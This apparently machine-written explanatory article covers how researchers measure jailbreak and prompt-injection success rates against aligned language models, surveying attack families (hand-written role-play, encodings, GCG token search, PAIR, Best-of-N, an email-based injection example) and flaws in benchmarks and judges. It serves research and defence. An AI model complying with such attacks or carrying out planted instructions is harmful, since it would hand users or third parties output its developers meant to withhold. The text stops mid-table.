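# Measuring how often adversarial prompts succeed against aligned language models, and explaining why

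## Aligned models, adversarial prompts and the attack success rate

An aligned language model is trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests; the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. An adversarial prompt is an input built to make such a model produce output that its developers trained it to avoid. Researchers compare attacks and models mainly by the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), looked at 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them relied on this rate alone. The rate is easy to compute, but interpreting it takes some knowledge of how the models work, what the attacks do and who decides that an attack has succeeded.

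### How a chat model writes, and how it comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate an answer, the software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a stop marker. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. With random draws, the model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it fully on the next.

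Chat works the same way. The application joins the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into one long sequence, with special markers where each turn begins, and the model continues from the marker that opens its own turn. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that this limits an attacker, because users can write anything inside their own messages but cannot change the markers or the earlier turns.

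Developers train an aligned model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. The result, called a base model, continues text in the style of the internet. It follows instructions poorly, because internet text contains few instructions paired with answers, and it reproduces the toxicity of its sources. Alignment training then adjusts the same network. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks phrased as instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises the others. Pre-training has already exposed the model to plenty of harmful material, which an attacker wants to extract.

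Some developers publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists harm minimisation as one of five values meant to guide the company's models.

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, typically with a formula such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual training as a binary choice in which the model should comply fully with a safe request and decline an unsafe one outright. The model's response then depends on how the request sounds. The paper shows this with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had gone through refusal training, answered the neutrally worded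 prompt in full and refused the blunter one.

For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a different scheme, in which the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research in the same direction. This kind of training makes attack success harder to measure. When a model either complies or declines, the absence of a refusal is at least a rough sign that an attack worked. But if a model discusses the topic and withholds the dangerous part, the attack has failed even though the model did not refuse.

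### From altered photographs to altered prompts

Adversarial prompts are a recent case of an older problem. By 2014, researchers had found that they could make an image classifier assign a picture to a wrong class of their choosing by changing its pixels so slightly that a person might not notice. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. The classifier's output is a smooth function of the pixel values, so its gradient shows how to adjust each pixel to make the wrong label more probable. Repeating the adjustment several times is often enough to produce that label.

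This method is hard to apply to text because tokens are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one per cent but cannot make such a small change to a word, so attacks on text have to swap whole tokens and check the result. Researchers still built successful attacks, first against systems that classify documents, detect sentiment or answer questions.

An attacker targeting a chat model wants to elicit some kind of harmful behaviour, rather than a single wrong label. The alteration also does not have to be small. A forged road sign must still look like a road sign to other drivers, but someone typing into their own chat window does not have to fool other people, so the prompt can be as long or as strange as they like.

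### Who attacks, and with what access

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that a user sends to get round the model's refusals. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party has planted the adversarial text in material that the model processes on the user's behalf. For example, an attacker might send instructions to forward private correspondence to someone whose assistant reads and writes their email, and the assistant may carry them out when it processes the message. This can happen because these models take in data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks. The victim is usually the user, and the attacker may need to keep the planted text hidden. Terminology is not settled, and NIST also calls some attacks by the user "direct prompt injection". Using "prompt injection" only for the third-party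 case avoids confusion about who is attacking whom.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box access includes the model's weights and gradients, which anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model. Black-box access is limited to the model's answers, for example through a chat window or a paid API. NIST calls everything in between grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Access is one part of the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. A success rate measured under one threat model can be badly wrong for another.

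### The main families of attack

Surveys divide the attacks differently, mostly because they sort by different criteria. *JailMeter* (2026) uses five types, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses six, and Xu and colleagues use seven. Chu and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt, while Xu and colleagues sort them by their dominant mechanism. The following kinds recur under different names.

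Hand-written scenarios are the oldest kind of adversarial prompt. In an early attack on ChatGPT, users claimed to be researchers studying the harms of language models and asked for test cases of what a model should never say. Other scenarios give the model an unscrupulous persona, or start with innocent questions and work up to the harmful one over several turns.

Encodings and translations change the form of a request but keep its content. The attacker writes the request in Base64 (a standard way of representing data as letters and digits), in a simple cipher, or in a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu. The attacker hopes that the model can still understand the request but that its safety training covered few inputs of that form.

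Optimised token strings come from a computer search for text, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model comply when added to a request. The search usually pursues a harmful-prefix objective, meaning it looks for an input that makes the model *begin* its answer with chosen words, in the expectation that the rest will comply too. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to propose token swaps, so it needs white-box access. Strings found on an open-weight model sometimes work on other models, including closed ones.

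Another family of attacks uses a second language model to write the prompts. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model revises the prompt based on the score. PAIR and TAP, two methods of this type, need only black-box access, and their prompts read like ordinary language.

Attacks that use random variation rely on many attempts rather than a clever prompt. Best-of-N, the standard example, makes a random change to the prompt on each attempt and continues until the model complies.

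Adversarial prompts can include altered images, like the original adversarial examples. Many models now accept pictures, which a vision component converts into numerical vectors. The language model processes these vectors much as it does tokens. Since pixel values are continuous, the attacker can use gradients directly to alter the image. Carlini and colleagues found that such images easily made open-source models produce harmful output that they normally would not.

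Another group of attacks, unlike the rest, uses no adversarial prompt. The attacker sends the plain request and changes the settings that control how the software picks tokens. Chu and colleagues count this as a family of attack, while *JailMeter* leaves it out of its collection, which consists of prompts.

### Computing the rate

Measurement starts from a set of base requests: plain harmful requests, before any attack alters them. The tester applies the attack to each one, sends the result to the model and passes the answer to a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. The judge decides whether the answer fulfils the base request. If there are n base requests, and S_i is 1 when the judge finds a success on request i and 0 when it does not, then

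ASR = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n) / n.

Suppose a tester has 200 base requests. Without the attack, 6 of them get a harmful answer, so the baseline rate is 6/200, or 3%. With the attack and one attempt per request, 58 get a harmful answer, so the single-attempt attack success rate, written ASR@1, is 58/200, or 29%. Suppose the tester then makes ten attempts per request and counts a request as successful if at least one attempt gets a harmful answer. If 120 requests are successful, ASR@10 is 120/200, or 60%.

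The attack success rate, as usually reported, is the fraction of attack *goals* that the attacker reached, not the fraction of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Xu and colleagues instead define the rate over attempts. In the example, the ten attempts on each request make 2,000 in all, and if 580 of them succeeded, their formula would give 29%, while counting by requests gives 60%. Chu and colleagues write the formula as successful queries over total queries, yet for one of their attacks they sample fifty answers per question and count the question as a success if any of the fifty is. *JailMeter* combines 60 malicious questions with 11 methods into 660 adversarial prompts. A rate over the 660 prompts and a rate over the 60 questions would measure different things, and a reader who sees only a percentage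 cannot tell which one it is.

The baseline rate matters too, since without it nobody can say what the attack contributed. The results of Chu and colleagues contain an odd case. Against Meta's Llama 3, their plain questions succeeded 39% of the time. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, succeeded 0% of the time, as did rewriting the questions in Base64. Those "attacks" made the model safer. (The 39% itself needs caution, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that a good many of the questions were not really harmful.)

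### Two reasons for measuring, and why the number misleads

Some testers want to estimate what real attackers achieve, so their threat model has to reflect the access, patience and money that real attackers have. Others want to probe the model's worst case, so they can use any valid input, even one that nobody is likely to send. Carlini and colleagues, who mostly pursue the second aim, compare it to studying how a self-driving car handles the worst possible situation, even if no attacker would try to cause a crash.

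The two aims can yield answers that sound contradictory but are compatible, because an attack can become too laborious for most people while remaining possible for a skilled and persistent team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that attacks that elicit harmful output have become more difficult, though rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps still sometimes works. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise found that success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025. Yet in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with most of the leading laboratories, Davies reports a jailbreak for every frontier model tested. These jailbreaks also meet a demanding standard called universal, which means that a recipe works repeatedly across a long harmful task.

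An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. A high rate may mean that the model is weak, but it may also mean that the judge was lenient and accepted answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful, or that the attacker had many tries. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026) gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection, assuming ten attempts. The same rate with only one attempt would be much worse.

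Low attack success rates are more likely to mislead than high ones, because developers hope to see them. A harmful answer proves that the model can fail, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this much effort, didn't find a way to produce one. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can do, and Carlini and colleagues showed that the leading text attacks of 2023 could miss adversarial inputs even when the experimenters knew that such inputs existed.

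## Stating what is to be measured and choosing the requests

A tester who reports an attack success rate of 29% on 200 requests has measured how well the attack works on those requests. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how well the model would resist the requests attackers will really send, or whether this attack is better than another. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what it takes to support these broader claims. They used tools from statistics and from social science, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy.

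### The rate as an estimate

Their analogy is a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are facts about the people in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better also claims that the difference would appear among patients outside the trial, and that three-year survival is a good enough measure of "better", given that treatments also have costs and side effects. A researcher who finds that a new jailbreak scores 65% and an older one 40%, and calls the new one superior, makes two equivalent claims, often without stating them.

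The survival rates in the trial are estimates of quantities in the wider patient population. Statisticians call such a quantity an estimand. For a jailbreak, the estimand is the attack success probability α, and Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a threat model with three parts. The success criterion s determines, for any request and answer, whether the answer is the kind of behaviour the tester is worried about. The distribution D describes how often each harmful request comes up. The conditions C cover the attacker's method, access and resources. Then

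α = the probability that s(answer, request) = 1, for a request drawn at random from D and attacked under C.

A tester rarely has direct access to s or D, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of base requests in place of D. The resulting ASR is an estimate of α.

Two such estimates support a conclusion about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if two conditions hold. The first is *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the estimands are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would not show which treatment was better, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same flaw in published work on jailbreaks, including a comparison of two attacks that had very unequal numbers of attempts. Other mismatches are harder to spot. Studies differ in whether they test an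 attack on the requests used to tune it or on new ones, and in whether they allow a different adversarial prompt for each request or look for a single prompt that works on all of them. Researchers report all of these numbers as "attack success rate", and even the narrower label "Top-1" means different things in different papers.

The other condition is *measurement validity*, meaning that each rate accurately measures its estimand. It fails when the list of requests does not represent D, or when the judge departs from s. For example, a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can make two equally robust models look different. Even an accurate rate can be irrelevant to safety if the definition of undesirable behaviour is poorly chosen, as it would be if a tester defined it as any answer containing the word "hibiscus".

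Collecting more requests solves neither problem. If the n requests were a random sample from D, the usual 95% margin of error on a rate p would be about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 50%, that is 14 percentage points with 50 requests and 6 points with 313. But researchers pick most request lists by hand, and the formula doesn't account for whether the list resembles what attackers want, which is probably the larger uncertainty.

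Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains the new version of a model on a benchmark's requests, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both versions. A comparison can also be fair when the procedures differ. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs separate materials in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech for both.

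### Writing a threat model

The threat model is easiest to understand from examples. Here are two illustrative ones for the same chat service.

| | Casual user | Well-funded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer to one forbidden question | Dependable help through every step of a harmful project |
| Success criterion | The answer contains specific, correct information that the provider's policy forbids | A specialist confirms that the answers would advance the project |
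| Requests | What users of the service ask, in realistic proportions | A few high-stakes tasks |
| Access | The chat window | The paid API, plus open-weight models on which to develop attacks |
| Permitted changes | The text of the user's own messages | Any input the API accepts, including images and sampling settings |
| Budget | Ten attempts in an evening | Months of skilled work and a large computing budget |

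The threat models of the casual user and the well-funded attacker lead to different experiments. The casual user's threat model excludes running a gradient search but includes pasting in a string that someone else found and published. The way to summarise the results also differs. An average over many requests suits the casual user, since it approximates how often such people get what they want. It suits the well-funded attacker badly, because that attacker needs only one project to succeed.

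A threat model should also list what it excludes. Xu and colleagues allow both black-box and white-box attackers, but rule out fine-tuning the model, access to its training data, and pre-filling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. They exclude these because they want to study weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. A company whose API lets customers pre-fill answers would need a different threat model.

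A study should state its attack budgets in numbers, because attacks with similar success rates can need very different amounts of time or numbers of queries. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *JailbreakRadar*, timed the attacks on its full set of questions. GCG took about 36 hours per model on average, while GPTFuzz, which makes random changes to hand-written prompts, took under six. On the five open models that both attacks targeted, their average success rates were 57% and 53%. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has a public leaderboard for attacks and defences that lists each attacker's access to the model and average number of queries next to the success rate. Against one defended version of Llama 2, it lists 25 queries for one attack and 12.8 million for another.

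### The standard request sets

Much current work still takes its base requests from sets published in 2023 and 2024. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench along with the GCG attack. AdvBench contained 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, though later papers count 520 behaviours. The behaviours were meant only to test whether a single attack string could make a model *attempt* to comply with as many of them as possible. The paper explicitly avoids debating what models should be allowed to write. The requests only had to be ones that most aligned models refused when asked directly.

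Other researchers then used such lists to support much more general claims, so the lists' faults began to matter. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the sets then in use. In AdvBench, which a language model had written, 24 of the 520 requests were for bomb-making instructions. An attack that worked only on those would score 4.6% for what is effectively one success. They also found a question asking whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms", with no symptoms given, and a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which presumably no model has. A third set included a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed.

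These faults distort the success rate in different directions. Permitted requests raise the rate, because the model answers them without any attack. Unanswerable requests lower the rate under a strict judge, because no answer can meet its criteria, but they can raise the rate under a lenient judge that accepts any answer without a refusal.

Later sets of requests were designed to fix flaws in earlier ones. *HarmBench* (2024) aimed for breadth and comparability, and tested 18 attack methods on 33 models in a common framework. It added requests for copyrighted text, as well as "contextual" requests, which place the harmful aim in a longer scenario. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that such scenarios substantially increase jailbreak success.

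Chao and colleagues objected to duplicates and impossible requests in earlier datasets, so they assembled 100 distinct requests that a model can fulfil in text. They wrote 55 of them and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a fake charity's business model with a request for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model or defence that merely reacts to alarming words will refuse both.

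Souly and colleagues applied the strictest rules in choosing their 313 requests. Each had to be distinct, specific enough for a person to grade the answer, easy enough for a moderately capable model, and refused by the leading models of the time. A person with internet access also had to be able to write a good answer within an hour. That last rule makes grading easier and means that publishing the answers reveals little new information. However, it also prevents the set from measuring how much a model would help a well-funded attacker, who wants information that an hour of searching would not provide.

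Researchers still use AdvBench despite the criticism. *ALTSTEER* used all 520 of its requests in August 2026, along with the 100 from JailbreakBench, and *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) combined it with HarmBench. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used a well-known subset of 50 requests without the duplicates. Removing duplicates does not fix the wording, however. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of blunt phrases, such as "commit identity theft", which even unskilled criminals would seldom type. A model can look well defended on such requests because the wording triggers the refusal.

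Choosing requests carefully seems to make the measured rate of unsafe answers depend less on the scoring procedure. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) took the requests and scoring procedures of five benchmarks and tested every combination on 13 open models. With requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across scoring procedures. With requests from HarmEval, whose makers selected them with a toxicity filter, the standard deviation was 0.20. Specific, answerable requests apparently lead to answers that are easier to grade.

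Even a carefully designed set of requests may measure more than one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages scores from several sets. On three of the four sets that plausibly test refusal of harmful requests, models passed 92% to 94% of the time on average, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still separated the models. Stewart and colleagues then asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the HarmBench results of 81 models.

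To test this, they fitted statistical models that predict whether a language model passes a request from the model's ability and the request's difficulty. Giving each language model separate ability scores for plain, contextual and copyright requests predicted held-back results better than the best version with a single score, with a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322 (lower is better). If there were only one tendency, a single score should have predicted as well. Copyright stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on what the model memorised in training. Even without the copyright requests, separate scores for plain and contextual requests predicted slightly better than one. Two language-model judges and a strict threshold determined what counted as a pass, so another scoring method might give a different structure. Still, two models with the same HarmBench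 average on this leaderboard can have quite different weaknesses.

### An audit of 160 requests

Chu and colleagues noticed the bomb requests in AdvBench and tried to avoid the known faults. They merged the usage policies of five companies into 16 categories of violation and collected ten questions for each, some from earlier sets and some from a language model. Two people then reviewed every question to make sure it violated the policy for its category. Yet when they sent the plain questions to eight models, the baseline rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna.

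So either popular models were complying with a third to a half of all harmful requests, or many of the requests were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found a good deal of evidence that many were not harmful. Those under "Adult Content", for example, include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. The companies' policies, on any reasonable reading, do not forbid answering these.

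The results by category, averaged over the eight models, fit this explanation:

| Category | Plain questions | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 64% |
| Impersonation | 88% | 61% |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% |
| Physical harm | 10% | 40% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 34% |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 38% |

In six of the 16 categories, the plain questions succeeded more often than the attacked ones. The average baseline in those six was 85%. Since all categories are the same size, the overall average of 41% implies a baseline of only about 15% in the other ten. The attacks probably did worse in the six categories because models willingly answer harmless questions until an attack adds a suspicious role-play or an encoding that the model cannot read. That would also explain why the role-play prompt AIM lowered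 Llama 3's rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked each of the ten political questions against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the study. It prohibited performing or facilitating political campaigning, including generating campaign materials for specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly have violated the policy for one question, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Llama 3 refused that question. Seven others were borderline, and complying with the remaining two would clearly not have violated the policy.

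The phrasing caused much of the trouble. Eight of the ten questions begin with "Can you" or "Could you", so a model can fairly answer yes without producing anything. One asks for "campaign materials" without mentioning politics, and Llama 3's answer was about marketing. The two clear non-violations were replies to requests for a candidate's policy proposals and for a large number of campaign posts. In both, Llama 3 only asked for more details. It might have written the material in a later turn, but the study tested only one turn.

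The seven borderline verdicts are debatable, because the policy also covered *facilitating* a campaign, and a strict reader could count general advice as facilitation. But even on that reading, the category can't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI's models often broke an explicit ban. The two reviewers seem to have checked whether each question was on a prohibited topic, which is easier than checking whether an answer would break a rule. Politics is also hard to benchmark in general. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) but much less so on political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29).

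Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a model a beginner's test in adult content and a graduate-level test in hate speech, then concluding that it is worse at one of the subjects. The comparison would make sense if the requests in each category were a sample of what users send.

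### What a baseline rate can reveal

The baseline rate is both a check on the requests and a reference point for the attack. *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreaks collected from the internet, included plain questions as a control, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes the same comparison.

A high baseline can come from harmless requests, a poorly protected model or a lenient judge, and telling these apart takes more than one set of requests or more than one model. Nguyen and colleagues measured a baseline of zero for Llama 2 on their 50 AdvBench requests under all three of their judging methods, whereas the same model's baseline was 31% on Chu and colleagues' questions. The judges and settings also differed between the studies, but a gap that large suggests that the questions were the main cause. Vicuna's baseline on the AdvBench requests was 24% and 30% under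 two of the methods and 4% under the third. Poor protection may explain the two higher figures, since Chu and colleagues note that Vicuna's developers built in no specific safeguards.

Subtracting the baseline from the attack success rate gives only a net effect. Let u be the number of requests that fail in plain form and succeed under attack, and v the number that succeed in plain form and fail under attack. With n requests and one attempt each way,

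ASR − baseline rate = (u − v) / n.

An attack that makes 30 out of 100 requests succeed, but makes 30 others fail that would have succeeded without it, has a net effect of zero, the same as an attack that does nothing. Publishing the result for each request lets readers tell the two attacks apart.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Most jailbreak studies treat a refusal as safe and compliance as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this, and there are good reasons to. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score and be useless, which is why the harmless partners in JailbreakBench matter. Souly and colleagues point out that a model only really helps an attacker if it is both willing and able to. An incoherent answer helps the attacker no more than a refusal does. Partial answers like those GPT-5 learned to give are neither refusal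 nor full compliance.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Researchers reduce safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's behaviour on those prompts to a score.

Despite this objection, refusal rates are useful for studying how attacks defeat refusal training. For that purpose, "the model complies with the request" is a good success criterion. But it is a mistake to present the result as a measurement of how dangerous the model is.

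### When the aim is only to find examples

Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, began in AI as a search for examples, and much of it still is. A tester who wants to know whether a model can produce a certain kind of harmful answer needs to find only one. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an existence proof and exempt it from their requirements. The tester is not estimating a rate, so there is no need for a population of requests or a baseline. Someone competent still has to confirm that the answer is harmful, and the tester should record how to reproduce it so that the developer can investigate.

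This kind of work can also find problems that nobody thought to list, and Anthropic has described it as a possible first step towards quantitative tests. Once somebody counts the problems, the statistical requirements apply again. If a team finds twelve problems in one model and five in another, it may simply have spent more time on the first.

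## Testing whether an attack is strong enough: Carlini et al. (2023)

An attack can fail because its search method is weak. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether aligned models stay aligned against a user who builds the worst possible input. The text attacks they tried rarely worked on Vicuna, an open model with some alignment training. Before drawing any conclusion about Vicuna, they tested the same attacks on problems the team had already solved by brute force, and the attacks failed on most of those too.

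### What counted as a success

Carlini and colleagues wanted a kind of harm that a program could check, so they chose toxic language. Each attack had a target of one to three tokens, such as a swear word, and an answer counted as toxic if it contained the target anywhere. An attack with input X succeeds when isToxic(Gen(X)) is true, where Gen(X) is the model's answer. They set the temperature to 0 so each prompt had only one possible answer. For a model that samples at random, they suggest counting an attack as successful when the probability of a toxic answer exceeds a threshold ε.

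Word lookup is a crude test of whether an attack succeeded. It counted one case as a success in which Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and that its programming required it to be polite. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten such cases in the sample they read. These errors raise the success rate, so they can't explain why the attacks did badly. The check would also miss abuse that didn't include the target word, but an attack that searches for one particular word is unlikely to produce such abuse.

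The criterion is hard to optimise directly. Checking whether a prompt leads to a toxic answer requires generating the answer one token at a time, and a gradient would have to pass back through every step. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a harmful-prefix objective, which requires the answer to begin with a short harmful string. Because the string is known in advance, a single run of the model on the prompt and string together gives the probability of every target token. This shortcut works because they found that a model that starts with harmful text usually continues it unaided.

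One more condition made their setting harder than earlier ones. The model's full input has the form

P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post,

where ‖ means "followed by", X is the part the attacker writes, and the other two parts are fixed. In a chat, P_post includes the marker that opens the model's turn. So the attacker never controls the tokens just before the answer, and has to influence the answer from a distance. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, had let the attacker write everything up to the model's first token. That is realistic for a tool that completes code, but not for a chatbot.

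### How ARCA and GBDA search over text

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^141 different 30-token prompts, so an attack needs a way to choose which ones to try. Carlini and colleagues tested two white-box methods that use gradients in different ways.

ARCA, which Jones and colleagues introduced, changes one token at a time, holding the others fixed while it looks for the best replacement. Running the model on all 50,000 candidates would be too slow, so ARCA uses gradients to estimate a score for each, computes exact scores for only the few most promising ones, and keeps the best. It cycles through the positions in this way until the model produces the target or the budget runs out. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. ARCA improves them somewhat by averaging gradients taken at several randomly chosen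 tokens. Jones and colleagues used it to find prompts that GPT-2 completed with the names of US senators, for example, and found that it beat GBDA across the behaviours they tested.

GBDA comes from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. It avoids choosing tokens until the end. For each position it stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it feeds the model a blend of all the tokens in those proportions. A model represents token j internally as a vector e(j), called its embedding, so the blend for one position is

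e(π) = π_1 e(1) + π_2 e(2) + … + π_V e(V),

where π_j is the probability of token j and V is the size of the vocabulary. The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. GBDA adds random noise in a way that pushes each blend towards a single token, and at the end it draws real tokens from the final probabilities. The weak point is this last step, since a blend can have the desired effect when none of the real prompts drawn from it does. Guo and colleagues deal with this by drawing repeatedly until one works.

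GBDA worked well in its original setting, where it cut the accuracy of BERT, an earlier language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% at sorting news articles by topic. Any wrong topic counted as a success in that test. Making a chat model write one particular word, with fixed text between the adversarial prompt and that word, is much harder.

### The results on text

For each test, Carlini and colleagues took a harmless conversation from a public dataset, cut it off after a random number of rounds, and let the attack add 30 tokens. In the "distant" version these tokens came before the user's question, and in the "nearby" version they came after it. The three models were GPT-2, which had neither chat nor alignment training; LLaMA, which the paper describes as trained to chat but not aligned; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with further fine-tuning. The success rates were:

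| Model | ARCA, distant | GBDA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

ARCA's low success rate against an aligned model is weak evidence that alignment protects it, because ARCA can also fail against an unaligned model. In the nearby setting, ARCA succeeded on 61% of the tests against LLaMA, which had no alignment training, and on only 8% against the model fine-tuned from it. In the distant setting, which puts the attacker's tokens on the other side of the question, ARCA succeeded on just 2% of the tests against LLaMA.

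Vicuna is also a doubtful example of an aligned model. Carlini and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned to prevent toxic output, but Chu and colleagues note that its developers built in no specific safeguards.

The paper's summary of these numbers is too sweeping. It calls both attacks largely ineffective and says their success rates were much lower than the under 40% that Jones and colleagues had reported for toxic output from GPT-2. That description fits GBDA, and ARCA against Vicuna, but ARCA's 84% on GPT-2 is more than twice the earlier figure.

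### A robust model or a weak attack?

Vicuna's low attack success rates could mean either that few adversarial prompts of the permitted length exist for it, or that they exist and the attacks can't find them. Running the same attacks on more conversations would not show which explanation is right, since success rates would be low in either case.

Researchers who study image classifiers had met this problem many times, because stronger attacks later broke most published defences against adversarial examples. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical proof. A critic can refute a proof by pointing to a bad step, without proving the opposite. Similarly, a critic should be able to reject an evaluation by showing that its attack is too weak, without first breaking the defence.

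Their test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. They generate many altered copies of a clean picture, some that differ from it only slightly and others that differ by the maximum amount the threat model allows. They then retrain only the last layer of the defended classifier to put the slightly altered copies in one class and the maximally altered ones in another. Every maximally altered copy is now an adversarial example for the clean picture, so an adequate attack on this modified classifier should nearly always succeed, and they set the passing mark at 95%.

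Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. One attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because its code had a bug that let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. After the researchers fixed the bug and allowed more steps, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defended model's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

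Two faulty evaluations passed the test, one of them because the attack itself worked but the evaluators had called it with the wrong labels. Conversely, four improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defence. If the planted examples are too easy to find, any attack will pass, and if they are too hard, a useful attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random attack to see how much of the success comes from luck.

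### Searching for solutions known to exist

Carlini and colleagues could not retrain the last layer of a language model in this way, so they built their tests by brute force:

1. They took a fragment of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. They put many different short token sequences in front of the fragment and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they sampled a million at random.
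3. They looked for fragments that were nearly always followed by the same token, with rare exceptions. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead.
4. They made the rarest of these tokens the target, fixing its probability at about one in a million.
5. They gave the attack the fragment and the target, and asked it to find a sequence that would make GPT-2 produce the target. Any sequence that worked would do, including one that the brute-force search had missed.

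The targets are harmless, because nobody can choose a swear word in advance and be sure that brute force will find a prompt for it. Working backwards from whatever the model happens to produce guarantees that every test has a solution. There were eight sets of tests, which varied the number of tokens the attacker controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20) and the number of tokens in the target. The average pass rates were:

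| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
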